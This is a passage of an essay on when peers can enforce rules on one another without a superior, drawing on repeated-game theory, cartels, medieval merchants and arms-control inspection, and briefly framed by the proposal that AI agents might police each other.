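# When Comparably Powerful Agents Can Hold One Another to a Rule, and When They Cannot

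## What peer enforcement is and when the threat of punishment is enough

Peer enforcement is the monitoring and punishment of rule-breakers by actors of similar standing, without a superior who can compel them. Herders who share a meadow practise it when they count one another's cattle and shut out whoever brings too many. Rival firms also practise it, as do great powers, which use harsher tools. Some AI researchers now propose that AI agents (language models that act through tools over many steps) could hold one another to rules in the same way, which gives new relevance to an old question in political theory about when equals can restrain an equal. Much depends on whom the rule protects. The limit on cattle protects the herders themselves, but it is far from obvious that peers will take as much trouble over rules that protect outsiders, people who benefit from a rule but have no part in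 enforcing it.

The political economist Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the Commons*, models the meadow as a game between two herders. The meadow can feed a certain number of animals well. If each herder grazes half that number, each earns 10 units of profit. If one keeps to his half while the other grazes as many as he likes, the first loses 1 and the second earns 11. If neither holds back, both earn nothing. Whatever his neighbour does, a herder earns one unit more by overgrazing, so if both act in their own interest, each earns 0 instead of 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

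Overgrazing here is defection, which means breaking a rule for private gain at others' expense. A sanction is any loss the others then impose on the defector, such as a fine, exclusion, or war.

Peers here are actors of comparable power, meaning that no single actor can defeat all the others together and each can impose a real loss on any other. The first condition is an old idea. Thomas Hobbes observed in *Leviathan* (1651) that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others in the same danger. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, in the "Laws and Morals" chapter of *The Concept of Law*, used the term "approximate equality" for the fact that nobody is so much stronger than everyone else that he could dominate them alone for more than a short time. Hart thought that this fact, more than any other, makes mutual forbearance necessary. Peer enforcement also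 requires the second condition, because Hobbes's weakest person may be harmless until he finds allies, and a member who cannot hurt anyone adds nothing to the threat of punishment.

### Self-defence, policing and collusion

Retaliation by a victim becomes peer enforcement when others who were not harmed back the victim. The inshore fishery at Alanya, in Turkey, is an example. About 100 fishers work there, and Ostrom describes how, from the early 1970s, members of a local cooperative spent more than a decade working out a way to share the fishing sites. Each September the fishers draw lots for named sites. They each move one site east every day until January, and then one site west, so that everyone gets a turn at the best places. A fisher who goes to a good site out of turn will find its rightful holder already there. If the holder drives him off, that is self-defence. It becomes peer enforcement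 because the other fishers support the holder, even though they have lost nothing that day, since each wants his own turn to be safe. They have settled the few infractions at the local coffeehouse. The state has some role, since the fishers deposit their signed list with the mayor and the gendarme every year and national legislation gives such cooperatives a say over local arrangements, but officials do not monitor the sites or punish cheats.

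Peer enforcement differs from the enforcement by a superior that the English legal philosopher John Austin described. As Payandeh (2010) recounts in *The Concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart*, Austin held that law consisted of a sovereign's commands, backed by the threat of a sanction. He defined a sovereign as someone whom most of society habitually obeys and who habitually obeys nobody. Hart rejected that picture and considered a society that, much like a group of peers, has shared rules but no officials. He thought such a society could work if it was small and homogeneous. Otherwise, nobody could settle doubts about what the rules required or change them on purpose, and enforcement would be patchy.

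A superior can also fail to enforce a rule, mostly because it lacks information. Ostrom adds to the meadow example an authority that fines overgrazers 2 units. If the authority never errs, a herder whose neighbour holds back earns 10 by holding back and 9 by overgrazing, so both hold back. If it fines only 70% of overgrazers and mistakenly fines 30% of those who hold back, holding back yields an average of 9.4 and overgrazing 9.6. Both herders then overgraze, and each ends with an average of −1.4, which is worse than having no authority. With these payoffs, the authority has to be right more than 75% of the time to deter overgrazing. Herders who use the same meadow every year already see much of what the authority would have to find out, and they have a reason to report one another. Ostrom therefore proposes that they write their own contract and pay someone to enforce it. This is only partly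 peer enforcement, because the herders monitor one another but rely on a hired enforcer to compel compliance.

Collusion is coordination among peers to gain at outsiders' expense, and it is enforced in the same way as the rule in the meadow example. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) model a market with two firms, no production costs and a price that falls as total output rises. Competing firms produce more than the amount that would maximize their joint profit. If they agree to limit output, they can share a monopoly profit, and they can deter cheating by threatening to make the cheat stand aside for a while as the other firm supplies the market. Farrell and Maskin find that sufficiently patient firms can sustain any split of the full monopoly profit that gives each more than a ninth of it. If the firms compete on price instead of output, the minimum share rises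 to nearly a third.

The herders protect the meadow by monitoring and punishing one another, and these firms use the same methods at their customers' expense. Monitoring and punishment can enforce bad rules as well as good ones, so a group's skill at enforcement alone should not reassure the people outside it.

### Hobbes's doubt and the folk theorem

Hobbes doubted that equals could keep agreements at all. If two people promise to act in turn and no one has power over them both, he argued, whoever acts first has no assurance that the other will follow, because words are too weak to restrain ambition and greed. Each person also judges for himself whether his fears are justified, so any reasonable suspicion voids the promise. For Hobbes, agreements bind only when some coercive power can threaten a punishment greater than the benefit people expect from breaking them.

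Yet *Leviathan* also contains a good part of the case against this. Hobbes imagines a Fool who holds that it is reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes's reply hardly depends on a sovereign. In a state of war nobody can survive alone, so everyone needs allies. A man who shows that he will deceive his allies can expect no alliance to take him in or keep him, except by mistake, and it is foolish to stake one's life on other people's mistakes. His peers punish him by excluding him. Hobbes confined the argument to cases where one side has already kept its part of the agreement or where some power can make the other do so, so he did not think it refuted his own doctrine. I think later game theorists applied the argument well beyond those cases.

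Theorists model peer enforcement as a repeated game, in which the same players meet round after round. Each player values a payoff in the next round at d times the same payoff today, where d, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Each also has a floor, the lowest payoff the others can hold him to when he responds as well as he can. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version of the folk theorem, that patient enough players, with d close enough to 1, can sustain practically any feasible outcome that leaves each of them above the floor. Players sustain an outcome by making it self-enforcing, so that each does best to keep to it given what the others will do.

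In the simplest proof, everyone follows the agreement until somebody deviates, and the others then hold the deviator to his floor for ever. He gains once but loses in every later round, so the loss outweighs the gain when d is close enough to 1. In Ostrom's meadow, a herder who cheats gains 1 unit, then loses 10 in every later season if both herders overgraze from then on. Restraint is therefore at least as good for him as cheating when 10d/(1 − d) is at least 1, which means d must be at least 1/11, a level that requires hardly any patience.

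The simple proof is incomplete because endless punishment may hurt the punishers too, and once the harm is done they may not want to go through with it. In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution, the others hold a deviator to his floor only for as many rounds as it takes to wipe out his gain. Play then moves to a new arrangement that gives everyone except the offender a small bonus. A punisher who shirks becomes the next target and forfeits the bonus, so punishing is in each punisher's own interest.

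The bonus works only if the group can reward some members without rewarding the offender. Fudenberg and Maskin give a three-player example in which all the players always receive the same payoff, so no one can hurt one player without hurting them all. The theorem fails there however patient the players are. Peers who always gain and lose together therefore seem poorly able to punish one another.

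The theorem shows, against Hobbes, that equals can sometimes keep an agreement without a sovereign, but it gives no reason to expect that a given set of equals will settle on restraint. In Rasmusen's (1992) summary, it means that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes, and both overgrazing for ever and the cartel are among them.

### How large the threat has to be

For a particular rule and a particular group, it helps to put numbers on the threat. Suppose that a defector gains g once. The others detect the defection with probability q, and if they do, they impose a loss of L in each of the next T rounds, after which everyone returns to the agreement. A loss one round away weighs dL today, a loss two rounds away weighs d²L, and so on up to round T. The weights d + d² + … + d^T add up to d(1 − d^T)/(1 − d). A player who compares expected gain with expected loss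 will therefore comply when

q × L × d(1 − d^T)/(1 − d) ≥ g.

This is Hobbes's own requirement, a punishment greater than the benefit of the breach, with allowance for delay and for the chance of escape.

Suppose a member of a group of five can gain 10 by defecting, and the other four can together impose a loss of 3 a round for the next five rounds. With a discount factor d of 0.9, the weights on those rounds add up to about 3.69, so the full loss is worth about 11.06 today. This is only slightly more than 10, so the threat deters defection only if q, the probability of punishment, is at least about 0.90. A member with a one in five chance of escaping punishment would defect.

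If one of the four punishers stays out, perhaps because punishing lowers its own payoff and the others seem able to manage without it, the threat weakens. Assuming the four contribute equally, L falls from 3 to 2.25 and the full loss falls to 8.29. The threat then fails even if detection is certain, and every member gains by breaking a rule that just held with all four punishing.

| Sanction | Loss per round (L) | Rounds (T) | Discount factor (d) | Value of the full loss | Detection needed for g = 10 |
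|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four punish | 3 | 5 | 0.9 | 11.06 | 0.90 |
| One stays out | 2.25 | 5 | 0.9 | 8.29 | cannot deter |
| One stays out, longer sanction | 2.25 | 7 | 0.9 | 10.56 | 0.95 |
| All four punish, less patient defector | 3 | 5 | 0.8 | 8.07 | cannot deter |
| All four punish without end | 3 | no limit | 0.9 | 27.00 | 0.37 |

The remaining three can make up for the absentee by punishing for seven rounds instead of five, if they are willing to bear the losses from punishing for that long. Each additional round deters less than the one before, though. Even a loss of 3 a round that never ended would have a discounted total of only 27, and less patient defectors give the later rounds very little weight.

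The condition also assumes that the peers never punish an innocent member. If they do so with probability x, q − x replaces q. The same subtraction produces Ostrom's figure of 75%: with a fine of 2 and a gain of 1, the probability of a deserved fine must exceed the probability of a mistaken one by more than 0.5. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) contains a folk theorem for players who have to infer defection from statistical evidence. Its guarantee is weaker because the equilibrium is only approximate and the players might start a punishment when all of them have complied.

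### Last rounds, decisive gains and forgiveness

All of this assumes that there will be a later chance to punish. Suppose the herders know that the meadow will close after a certain season. In that last season, neither can be punished later, so both overgraze. In the season before it, both know that they will overgraze in the last season whatever they do now. Neither has any future cooperation to withhold, so both overgraze then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier season, back to the first. Fudenberg and Maskin note that in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed and known end, the only equilibrium is defection in every round.

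Fudenberg and Maskin also note that people in experiments often cooperate anyway when the game is long. They build on an earlier explanation by the economists Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, that players are unsure about each other. If there is even a small chance that the other player is "crazy", meaning that he will punish a defection when a calculating player would not bother, then early defection becomes risky, and in a long enough game cooperation can last for most of it. The end of the game harms cooperation even less when nobody knows when it will come. If each round has a one-in-ten chance of being the last, the players should discount by 0.9 for that reason alone, and the compliance condition applies as before. Cooperation is at risk when a member knows that he is about to leave and the others do not. In the example of the five peers, a member who defects with only four rounds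 left to punish him loses at most 9.29, which is less than he gains.

A decisive gain is a gain from one defection large enough to put the defector beyond later punishment. A gain can be too large for the current punishment to deter without being decisive. An endless loss of 3 a round, for example, can deter a defection that gains 20 but not one that gains 30, and a group could look for a heavier sanction to deter the larger one. A decisive gain reduces L to zero, so neither certain detection nor a longer punishment helps. The Fool's best example in *Leviathan* is a man who breaks faith to seize a kingdom and can then ignore the power of other men.

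Hobbes gives two answers. Nobody can reasonably expect such an attempt to succeed, and success would teach others to try the same. The second answer does not apply to a decisive gain, because others could no longer threaten the usurper. The first is better, but it depends on the size of the prize. If an attempt succeeds one time in ten and otherwise brings the full sanction of 11.06, the expected gain exceeds the expected loss once the prize is worth about 100. Hobbes would have counted failure as death, a much heavier loss, so the prize would have to be larger, but a large enough prize would still make the attempt worthwhile. The peers' protection in such a case is their ability to stop the attempt while it is under way, since they cannot punish it after it succeeds. Comparable power at the outset does not guarantee this protection, because the defection destroys that balance.

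Punishers may also prefer to forgive. If two herders respond to one season's cheating by overgrazing forever, both lose, so the cheat can propose that they overlook it and go back to 10 each. Farrell and Maskin argue that if players can talk after a defection, a threat that leaves everyone worse off is hard to believe, and a player who expects to be forgiven will not fear the punishment. They call an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if the players never face a continuation that all of them would prefer to replace with another part of the same agreement.

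The remedy is a punishment that benefits the punisher. In Farrell and Maskin's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while his partner gets −1. A player who cheats does penance by cooperating for a round while the other defects. The victim gets 3 instead of 2 that round, so he has no reason to let the offender off. The offender has a reason to submit because he can return to 2 a round only after the penance, and refusing only postpones it. A single round of penance is enough when d is at least 1/3. Fines and forfeited shares also benefit the punisher, but price wars and real wars usually do not.

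Some games have no such punishment. In a variant of stone-scissors-paper that Farrell and Maskin examine, players who can renegotiate cannot sustain anything better than the one-shot result. Their analysis covers only two players. In a larger group, the offender has more people to bargain with, and some of them may have lost nothing from the defection. If the rule protects outsiders, it may be that none of the peers lost anything from the defection or would lose anything by pardoning the offender.

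The compliance condition takes q, L and T as given, but peers have no authority above them to supply these values. Members must be able to detect defection, and enough of them must be willing to bear the burden of punishing it. They also need a shared standard of what counts as a violation, or they will punish one another over the disagreement. Their power must remain comparable, because a sanction that hurts an equal may not hurt a member who has become more powerful. Finally, the monitors must have no pact to spare one another, because such a pact can reduce the chance of punishment to zero even if every rule formally remains in force.

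## Whether peers can see a defection

The compliance condition uses a single number, q, for the probability that a defection leads to punishment. That probability depends on whether someone observes the act, attributes it to the right member, tells the others, and persuades them that the report is true. At Alanya these four steps take almost no effort, because the rightful holder meets the intruder on the site and has the signed list to back him up at the coffeehouse.

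In other groups, one of the steps often fails. A herder may see that the grass is too short without knowing whose cattle ate it. A merchant whose agent abroad has robbed him knows whom to blame, but the agent's next employer may live weeks away by sea, or may suspect that the merchant invented the theft to avoid paying the agent. Because every step must succeed, q is only about 0.66 if each step succeeds nine times in ten once the earlier ones have. The five peers in the earlier example needed a q of 0.90, which would require each step to succeed more than 97% of the time.

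### Price wars without a culprit

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel whose firms agree to restrict output but cannot see how much the others produce. Each firm knows only its own output and the market price. Because demand varies at random, a low price may mean either that a rival has cheated or that demand has fallen.

The firms can still cooperate by agreeing on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, everyone keeps output low. When the price drops below it, for whatever reason, everyone produces as much as they would without an agreement, and after a fixed number of rounds they all return to low output.

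An invented example shows how much profit this costs. Suppose each firm earns 10 a round under restraint and 4 a round in a price war, and can gain 4 once by cheating. The price falls below the trigger in one round out of ten when every firm is honest and in four out of ten when one cheats. Cheating therefore raises the risk of a war by 0.3, and only this difference deters anyone, just as q − x did in the compliance condition. With a discount factor of 0.9, a war must last at least four rounds for the threat to outweigh the gain from cheating. If wars last four rounds, the firms average ten rounds of restraint before each one, so their average profit falls from 10 to about 8.3 a round even though nobody cheats.

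Since cheating does not pay under the rule, each firm can infer that a low price came from weak demand. The firms start a price war anyway, because a firm that held back while the others fought would lose money, and because if the cartel ignored low prices, firms could cheat safely. Farrell and Maskin doubt this kind of threat, and here the firms also know that nobody deserves the punishment.

Better information is a cheaper remedy. Suppose the firms find a signal that gives a false alarm only once in fifty rounds and detects cheating four times in five. A single round of war is enough to deter cheating, and average profit rises to about 9.9. Each firm could pay up to 1.6 a round for the better signal and be no worse off.

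The economist Robert Porter looked for such wars in the records of the Joint Executive Committee, a legal cartel of three to five American railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. The committee set an official rate and allotted each railway a share of the traffic. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) describes Porter's 1983 test and reworks it with new data. Rates could fall without a price war, because the railways also competed with ships whenever the Great Lakes were free of ice. Porter allowed for this and for the arrival of new lines, and found that the remaining price movements fitted a switch between two patterns of behaviour better than a single pattern. He classed 246 of the 328 weeks as collusive, whereas reports in the trade press suggested 203.

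In Mariuzzo and Walsh's replication, the grain rate was about 45% higher in weeks classed as collusive from press reports than in other weeks, with costs and season held constant. The statistical classification gives a gap of nearly 90%, but it sorts the weeks partly by price, so the smaller figure is safer.

These price wars don't seem to have started because a particular railway was suspected of cheating. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, found some support for Green and Porter's theory. He tested four signs of cheating, such as one railway carrying an unusually large share of the grain, and found little evidence that any of them set off a war. Mariuzzo and Walsh compared the grain prices that New York traders had expected with the prices that followed, and found that mistaken forecasts preceded the breakdowns. This fits the theory's prediction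 that noise can start a war even when nobody has cheated. But in the theory a war follows bad news about demand, whereas Mariuzzo and Walsh describe an unexpected rise in the New York price, after which the railways realised that they had charged too little and carried too little. It is less clear why a missed profit should lead to a war.

Another, older reading is that the railways could not stop one another from cheating and the cartel kept failing. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, complain that later work on the committee has lost sight of this reading. They count this cartel as the least stable in the 19 industries whose case histories they compared, with episodes lasting under two years on average. The threat of a price war may support a cartel, but in their view an actual price war is rarely a sign of success.

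### How lasting cartels watch their members

Levenstein and Suslow put the average life of a cartel at about five years across a range of studies. Many cartels collapse within a year, while others last five to ten years and a few last for decades. Five years is not short for a business arrangement, since about 62% of new firms in American data they cite left their market within that time. The samples are far from random, though, because prosecutors chose some of the cartels and surviving records determined much of the rest.

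Cheating and disagreement ended between 24% and 59% of the cartels in four broad samples of international cartels. In the case histories, cheating ended only three of the 50 episodes, while new competitors ended more than a third and failed bargaining about a quarter. The figures differ partly because the broad samples count secret cheating together with open quarrels over market shares. Cheating still matters to cartels, since those that last long enough to attract a historian have usually worked hard to make it visible.

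Members of the citric acid cartel of the early 1990s, for example, exchanged monthly sales figures, and any company that sold more than its quota in a year had to buy citric acid the next year from one that had sold less than its quota. The makers of cartonboard in Europe sent their figures to Fides, a Swiss firm that added them up and sent back only totals. A member could see from its share of the total that it was losing ground, but it could not tell from the totals alone which rivals were gaining. Other cartels sold everything through a joint agency, which left members little opportunity to cut prices in secret. Seven of the 19 industries did this at some point, and most of the seven were among the more successful.

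Cartels have also had to decide whether to believe an accusation. American sugar refiners formed the Sugar Institute, which acted as a kind of court where an accused firm could try to prove its innocence. When members broke the rules, the others mostly ignored the violation or matched it, without starting a general price war. Bromine producers who broke their international agreement usually made a negotiated payment to the firms they had harmed. Levenstein's *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?* used the bromine cartel's records from 1885 to 1914 and found that members' knowledge of one another and their ability to design rewards and punishments both helped determine whether they could collude.

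Organisation may even make up for the difficulty of watching more members. In one set of American prosecutions that Levenstein and Suslow cite, 64% of cartels with more than ten members lasted six years or longer, compared with 52% of smaller ones. Large cartels usually relied on a trade association to collect information.

In a later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), the same two economists found that cartels were significantly less likely to break up if they had a plan for compensating members when demand shifted, and more likely to break up if they retaliated against suspected cheating. They conclude that "cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels". Cartels already in trouble have more occasion to punish, so this does not quite show that punishment destroys them. But it suggests that a group that keeps using its sanctions has a problem with information or with the agreement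 itself.

The evidence on patience is mixed. That study found that changes in how heavily individual firms discounted the future affected how long cartels lasted, while market interest rates did not. But *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) examined more than 500 cartels that the United States prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 and found that they were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high.

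Good information is also useless to a group that can no longer act on it. When the First World War cut off German exports of bromine, the American company Dow saw that the German producers could not punish it and began selling in the regions their agreement reserved for the Germans.

Cartel members do all this to protect their own profits. Cartels show that rivals can build elaborate monitoring systems when they would lose money without them, but they are little evidence of how hard rivals would look for violations that harm only outsiders.

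### Carrying news to people who were not there

Merchants scattered around a sea cannot meet every week, as a cartel's members can, so a dishonest agent can hope to find an employer who has not heard of him. The Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean, sent goods to agents in distant ports, who could easily have stolen them. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argued that the merchants hired agents only from their own group and shared news by letter about how each had behaved, so that an agent who cheated one of them lost the business of all.

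Greif argues that even a merchant who had not been robbed had a reason to join the boycott, because a known cheat costs more to employ. An honest agent stays honest partly because cheating would lose him future work from everyone in the group. A man whom the others already shun has no such work to lose, so an employer would have to pay him more to keep him from stealing. The traders also worked for one another. As Reason's *Trading on Reputation* describes, either of two men could be the principal in one deal and the agent in the next, so a cheat often had goods of his own in other members' hands.

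In Greif's best-known example, news reached Old Cairo around 1055 that Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, had embezzled a trader's money. Merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he compensated the victim.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject this account. They say that none of the examples offered as evidence shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used formal courts to enforce agreements with their agents. They think some traders did form a web of trusted associates, which helped with informal enforcement. In *Contract enforcement and institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), a reply to an earlier version of their paper, Greif argues that most of the court cases they cite have nothing to do with overseas agents, and that the courts played only a marginal part in that trade.

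The two sides are closer on information than on punishment. Both accept that reputation mattered among at least some of the traders, but they disagree over whether the whole group would boycott a man for cheating one member. Such a boycott would make the Maghribis a case of large-scale peer enforcement. It seems best to treat them as good evidence that news of misconduct could travel by letter, but as disputed evidence that a large group acted on it. *Enforcing cooperation among medieval merchants* (Harbord 2006) argues that when information was imperfect, a boycott may have worked only alongside other features of the traders' practice, which Greif had left out of his model.

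Letters work best among people who know one another. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) modelled a market where strangers meet, trade once and move on. They had in mind the private judges who applied merchants' own customary law, the "law merchant", at medieval fairs such as those of Champagne. The judge in their model only keeps a record and has no power to make anyone pay.

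Before a trade, each merchant can pay the judge a small fee to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him. If a merchant then cheats, the victim can pay to bring a complaint, and the judge may award damages. The cheat can refuse to pay, but the judge records the refusal, and anyone who asks about him later will know not to trust him. He pays as long as his future trade is worth more to him than the damages.

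The scheme has to give traders a reason to seek and supply information as well as to be honest. A merchant would rather save the fee and let others check, so the judge hears complaints only from those who asked about their partner beforehand. The damages also have to exceed the cost of complaining, or victims would not bother. Under these rules, traders do not need to know one another's histories, because the judge knows who has unpaid debts. The weak point is the judge, who could demand a bribe in return for a clean record. Milgrom, North and Weingast find conditions under which the prospect of losing his fees keeps him honest. Their model shows that a record can be enough without force, but the actual fairs are weaker evidence for this because the counts of Champagne also provided courts there.

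### When watching is free

Ostrom describes a simpler arrangement among irrigators in eastern Spain in *Governing the Commons*, the 1990 book that contains the meadow example. Farmers along a canal take water in a fixed order. The farmer whose turn is ending would like to keep his gate open longer, and the next farmer, who is waiting beside it, would like to open his own gate early. Each prevents the other from cheating, and this takes no extra effort because both are already there for their own water.

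The rotation covers all four steps. The person who would lose from the defection is present when it happens and can see who is responsible, and the fixed order makes the violation easy to explain to everyone else. A rule that let each farmer take a set volume of water whenever he liked might be just as fair, but someone would have to measure the flow at every gate. Peers can therefore choose rules partly for how easy it is to see violations.

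Such a design works only when a defection would harm one of the peers. Suppose the farmers also had to leave enough water in the canal for a town downstream. The farmer waiting at the gate would have no reason to object if his neighbour took some of the town's share, particularly if he planned to do the same. The group would then have to pay a guard or let the townspeople inspect the canal.

Ostrom's cases are mostly groups that had already succeeded, so they cannot show whether monitoring would help a group that lacks it. Slough, Rubenson, Levy and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management across Contexts*, using coordinated randomised trials in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda, on resources that included forests and groundwater. The trials introduced community monitoring in 400 communities and compared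 them with 347 others. Most of the 400 kept up regular monitoring for a year. In the six trials combined, resource use fell modestly, and users became modestly more satisfied and better informed.

These results suggest that outsiders can help a community start monitoring and that doing so has some effect. They do not isolate the effect of peer enforcement, because the programmes supplied information and organisation, and people may respond to learning that a forest is shrinking even if nobody threatens them. We would also expect small average effects if seeing a defection is only one of several conditions for deterring it.

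### The monitor's own reasons to keep quiet

*Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) shows that the victim of a defection may prefer to hide it from the others, and that harsh punishment can be the cause. In the cases discussed so far, the person who saw a defection wanted the others to know about it.

Suppose three traders, Ann, Bob and Carol, all deal with one another. Bob's future trade is worth 6 to him with Ann and 6 with Carol, and he could gain 10 by cheating Carol. Normally he would not, because both women would then shun him and he would lose 12. Now Ann cheats Bob, and the group's rule is to exclude cheats forever. Bob has lost his trade with Ann whatever he does, so he has only his 6 with Carol left to lose. Carol has not heard what happened and trusts him as much as before, so Bob does better to say nothing and cheat her for 10. If he told her, she would realise how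 little he now had to lose by cheating and would trust him with less.

Ali and Miller prove that, because of this temptation, permanent exclusion can support no more cooperation in any relationship than the two partners could have sustained on their own. Victims do not pass on the information that the group needs to carry out its threat. Their remedy is to let offenders back in eventually. If Ann will return soon enough for Bob's future trade with her to be worth 5 today, he has 11 to lose and will report her honestly. The exclusion must be long enough to deter Ann and short enough to keep Bob truthful. Under the compliance condition alone, a longer punishment always strengthens the threat, but here it can also reduce q.

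A monitor who is not a victim may stay silent simply because checking takes effort. This problem grows as compliance improves, because if nobody breaks the rule, a monitor who stops checking misses nothing. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes that an organiser occasionally ask a member in secret to break the rule, and pay the monitor for catching the violation. Airports similarly send testers through security with fake bombs.

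Suppose that a check costs the monitor 1 and that the organiser plants a violation once in every twenty rounds. A bonus of more than 20 for each planted violation found makes it worthwhile to check every round. The monitor must also face a penalty for accusing someone whom the organiser had told to comply, or he could collect every bonus by accusing everybody. Because his checks keep the other members compliant, he can expect any violation he finds to be a planted one.

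This answers the question in Rahman's title without an endless chain of monitors, but it requires an organiser who can keep a secret and whose promises of payment everyone believes. A group of equals has no such organiser by default. It could hire one, as Ostrom's herders hire an enforcer, but would then have to worry about whether the organiser is honest. The planted violations also have to be harmless, so peers can't use the method for some of the defections they would most like to detect.

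### Inspection between nuclear rivals

The United States and Russia had no authority above them when they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear forces. New START, a treaty that took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Satellite images can show how many missile silos and submarines a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries. The treaty therefore allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. In some inspections, the inspectors chose a missile and their hosts opened its front section so that the inspectors could count the warheads, which stayed covered to hide their design. The two governments also exchanged detailed data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or changed weapons.

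This gave each side first-hand evidence. Attribution was also easy, since a surplus warhead at a Russian base would almost certainly be Russian. But the information came from the party it might incriminate, and either side could cut it off.

Both governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from its bases, and in February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, it suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to keep to the numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications. Without inspections, American officials could judge Russian compliance only roughly. In its report on 2024, the State Department said that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit at times and might have exceeded it by a small number.

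The treaty allowed one extension, which the two countries used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026. By then almost six years had passed since the last inspection, and expiry removed the legal right to demand an inspection. It also ended the treaty's ban on interfering with the other side's satellites or hiding weapons from them.

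## Who pays for punishing a defector

Once a group knows who broke a rule, someone still has to punish the offender, which usually takes time or money or puts the punisher at risk. If the punishment works, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing, so each member has a reason to leave the job to the others. Economists call those who do so second-order free riders. Examples are a herder who keeps to his own share of the meadow but stays at home when his neighbours go to confront an overgrazer, and a great power that waits for another to confront a dangerous rival.

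Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, reduced the problem to a simple game. In each group of four, one randomly chosen player could steal 50 units from each of the other three. Any victim could then pay to have everyone's money returned. In some groups this cost 25, so a victim would gain by paying but would gain more if another victim paid instead. In other groups it cost 55, so a victim who paid lost 5, even though the three victims together got back 150.

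Suppose punishing the thief costs 25, and the victims are selfish and cannot talk to one another. A victim who pays ends up 25 better off. One who waits recovers 50 if somebody else pays and nothing otherwise, so waiting is just as good as paying when there is a 50% chance that somebody else will pay. If all three victims reason this way, each holds back about 71% of the time, and nobody pays about 35% of the time. With ten victims, the theft would go unpunished about 46% of the time, because each victim has more people to rely on. A defector may therefore be safer in a large group, even though more people could punish him.

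The 216 participants did somewhat better than this. When all the victims faced a cost of 25, at least one punished the thief after 73% of thefts. When they all faced a cost of 55, which no selfish player would pay, at least one still did so after 44%. Some people are evidently willing to punish at a loss, but the threat is weak when a thief keeps what he stole more than half the time.

### Punishing those who don't punish

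A group can try to punish members who fail to punish a defector. In Fudenberg and Maskin's equilibrium, a punisher who shirks becomes the next target, and so does anyone who then fails to punish the shirker. This works in their model because everyone sees every move and expects the others to do their part.

Real groups know less about which members would punish a defector. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) points out that nobody has occasion to punish when everyone obeys the rule, so a member who would never punish looks the same as one who would. Such members can become common without anyone noticing until somebody defects and goes unpunished.

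A good reputation can reward punishers instead. People may be less willing to cheat a trader known to pursue cheats, and honest traders may prefer to deal with him. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2020) places Greif's work on the Maghribi traders and the law-merchant model among early work that relied on reputation and exclusion. Greif's merchants had little to lose by shunning a known cheat.

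When everyone follows the rule for a long time, nobody has a chance to earn a reputation for punishing. When someone then defects, a member who prefers to stay out can say he doubts the evidence, and the others may not be able to tell whether he means it. Reputation seems most useful where punishing is already public and requires little sacrifice.

### Waiting until enough others join

People in small societies often punish an offender as a group, and only after finding out whether others support it. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd et al., 2010) models this with groups of 18. At the start, members who are willing to punish signal this, at some loss to themselves. If enough of them signal, they punish defectors together. Otherwise, none of them punishes.

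In the model, each punisher loses much less when several punish together. A lone punisher loses 1.5 units for each defector he punishes, where one unit is what a member gives up by cooperating for one round. Each of two punishers loses a quarter of that per defector, and each of four loses a sixteenth. A lone punisher who punished the 17 other members in the first round would lose 25.5 units, while each of four punishers who punished the remaining 14 would lose about 1.3.

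The threshold also reduces second-order free riding. If exactly enough members are willing to punish, as with the four punishers in the earlier example, punishment stops and cooperation fails as soon as one withdraws. If there are more than enough, a punisher would do better to stop and let the others carry on. Boyd et al. therefore find that punishers and non-punishers can coexist indefinitely. Groups of 18 with a threshold of four punishers achieve about two-thirds of the gains that higher thresholds could bring.

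The arrangement depends on members knowing in advance who will help punish. Signaling that willingness must require enough sacrifice to deter those who would signal and then leave the punishing to others. A population without punishers can also remain that way, since the first few make this sacrifice and seldom find enough allies. Boyd et al. show that punishers can become established if group members are slightly related and cooperation is valuable enough, but firms and states have no kinship to help them.

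I worry most about the assumption that punishers lose less in total as more of them join. Boyd et al. justify it by saying that a greatly outnumbered target is unlikely to hurt any of them. This is plausible when a band of foragers confronts one man, but less so when the target is comparably powerful. Without this assumption, punishers would have to be much more common before punishment could last. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) finds that coordinated punishment fails to spread once defectors can punish too.

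### Paying before anyone defects

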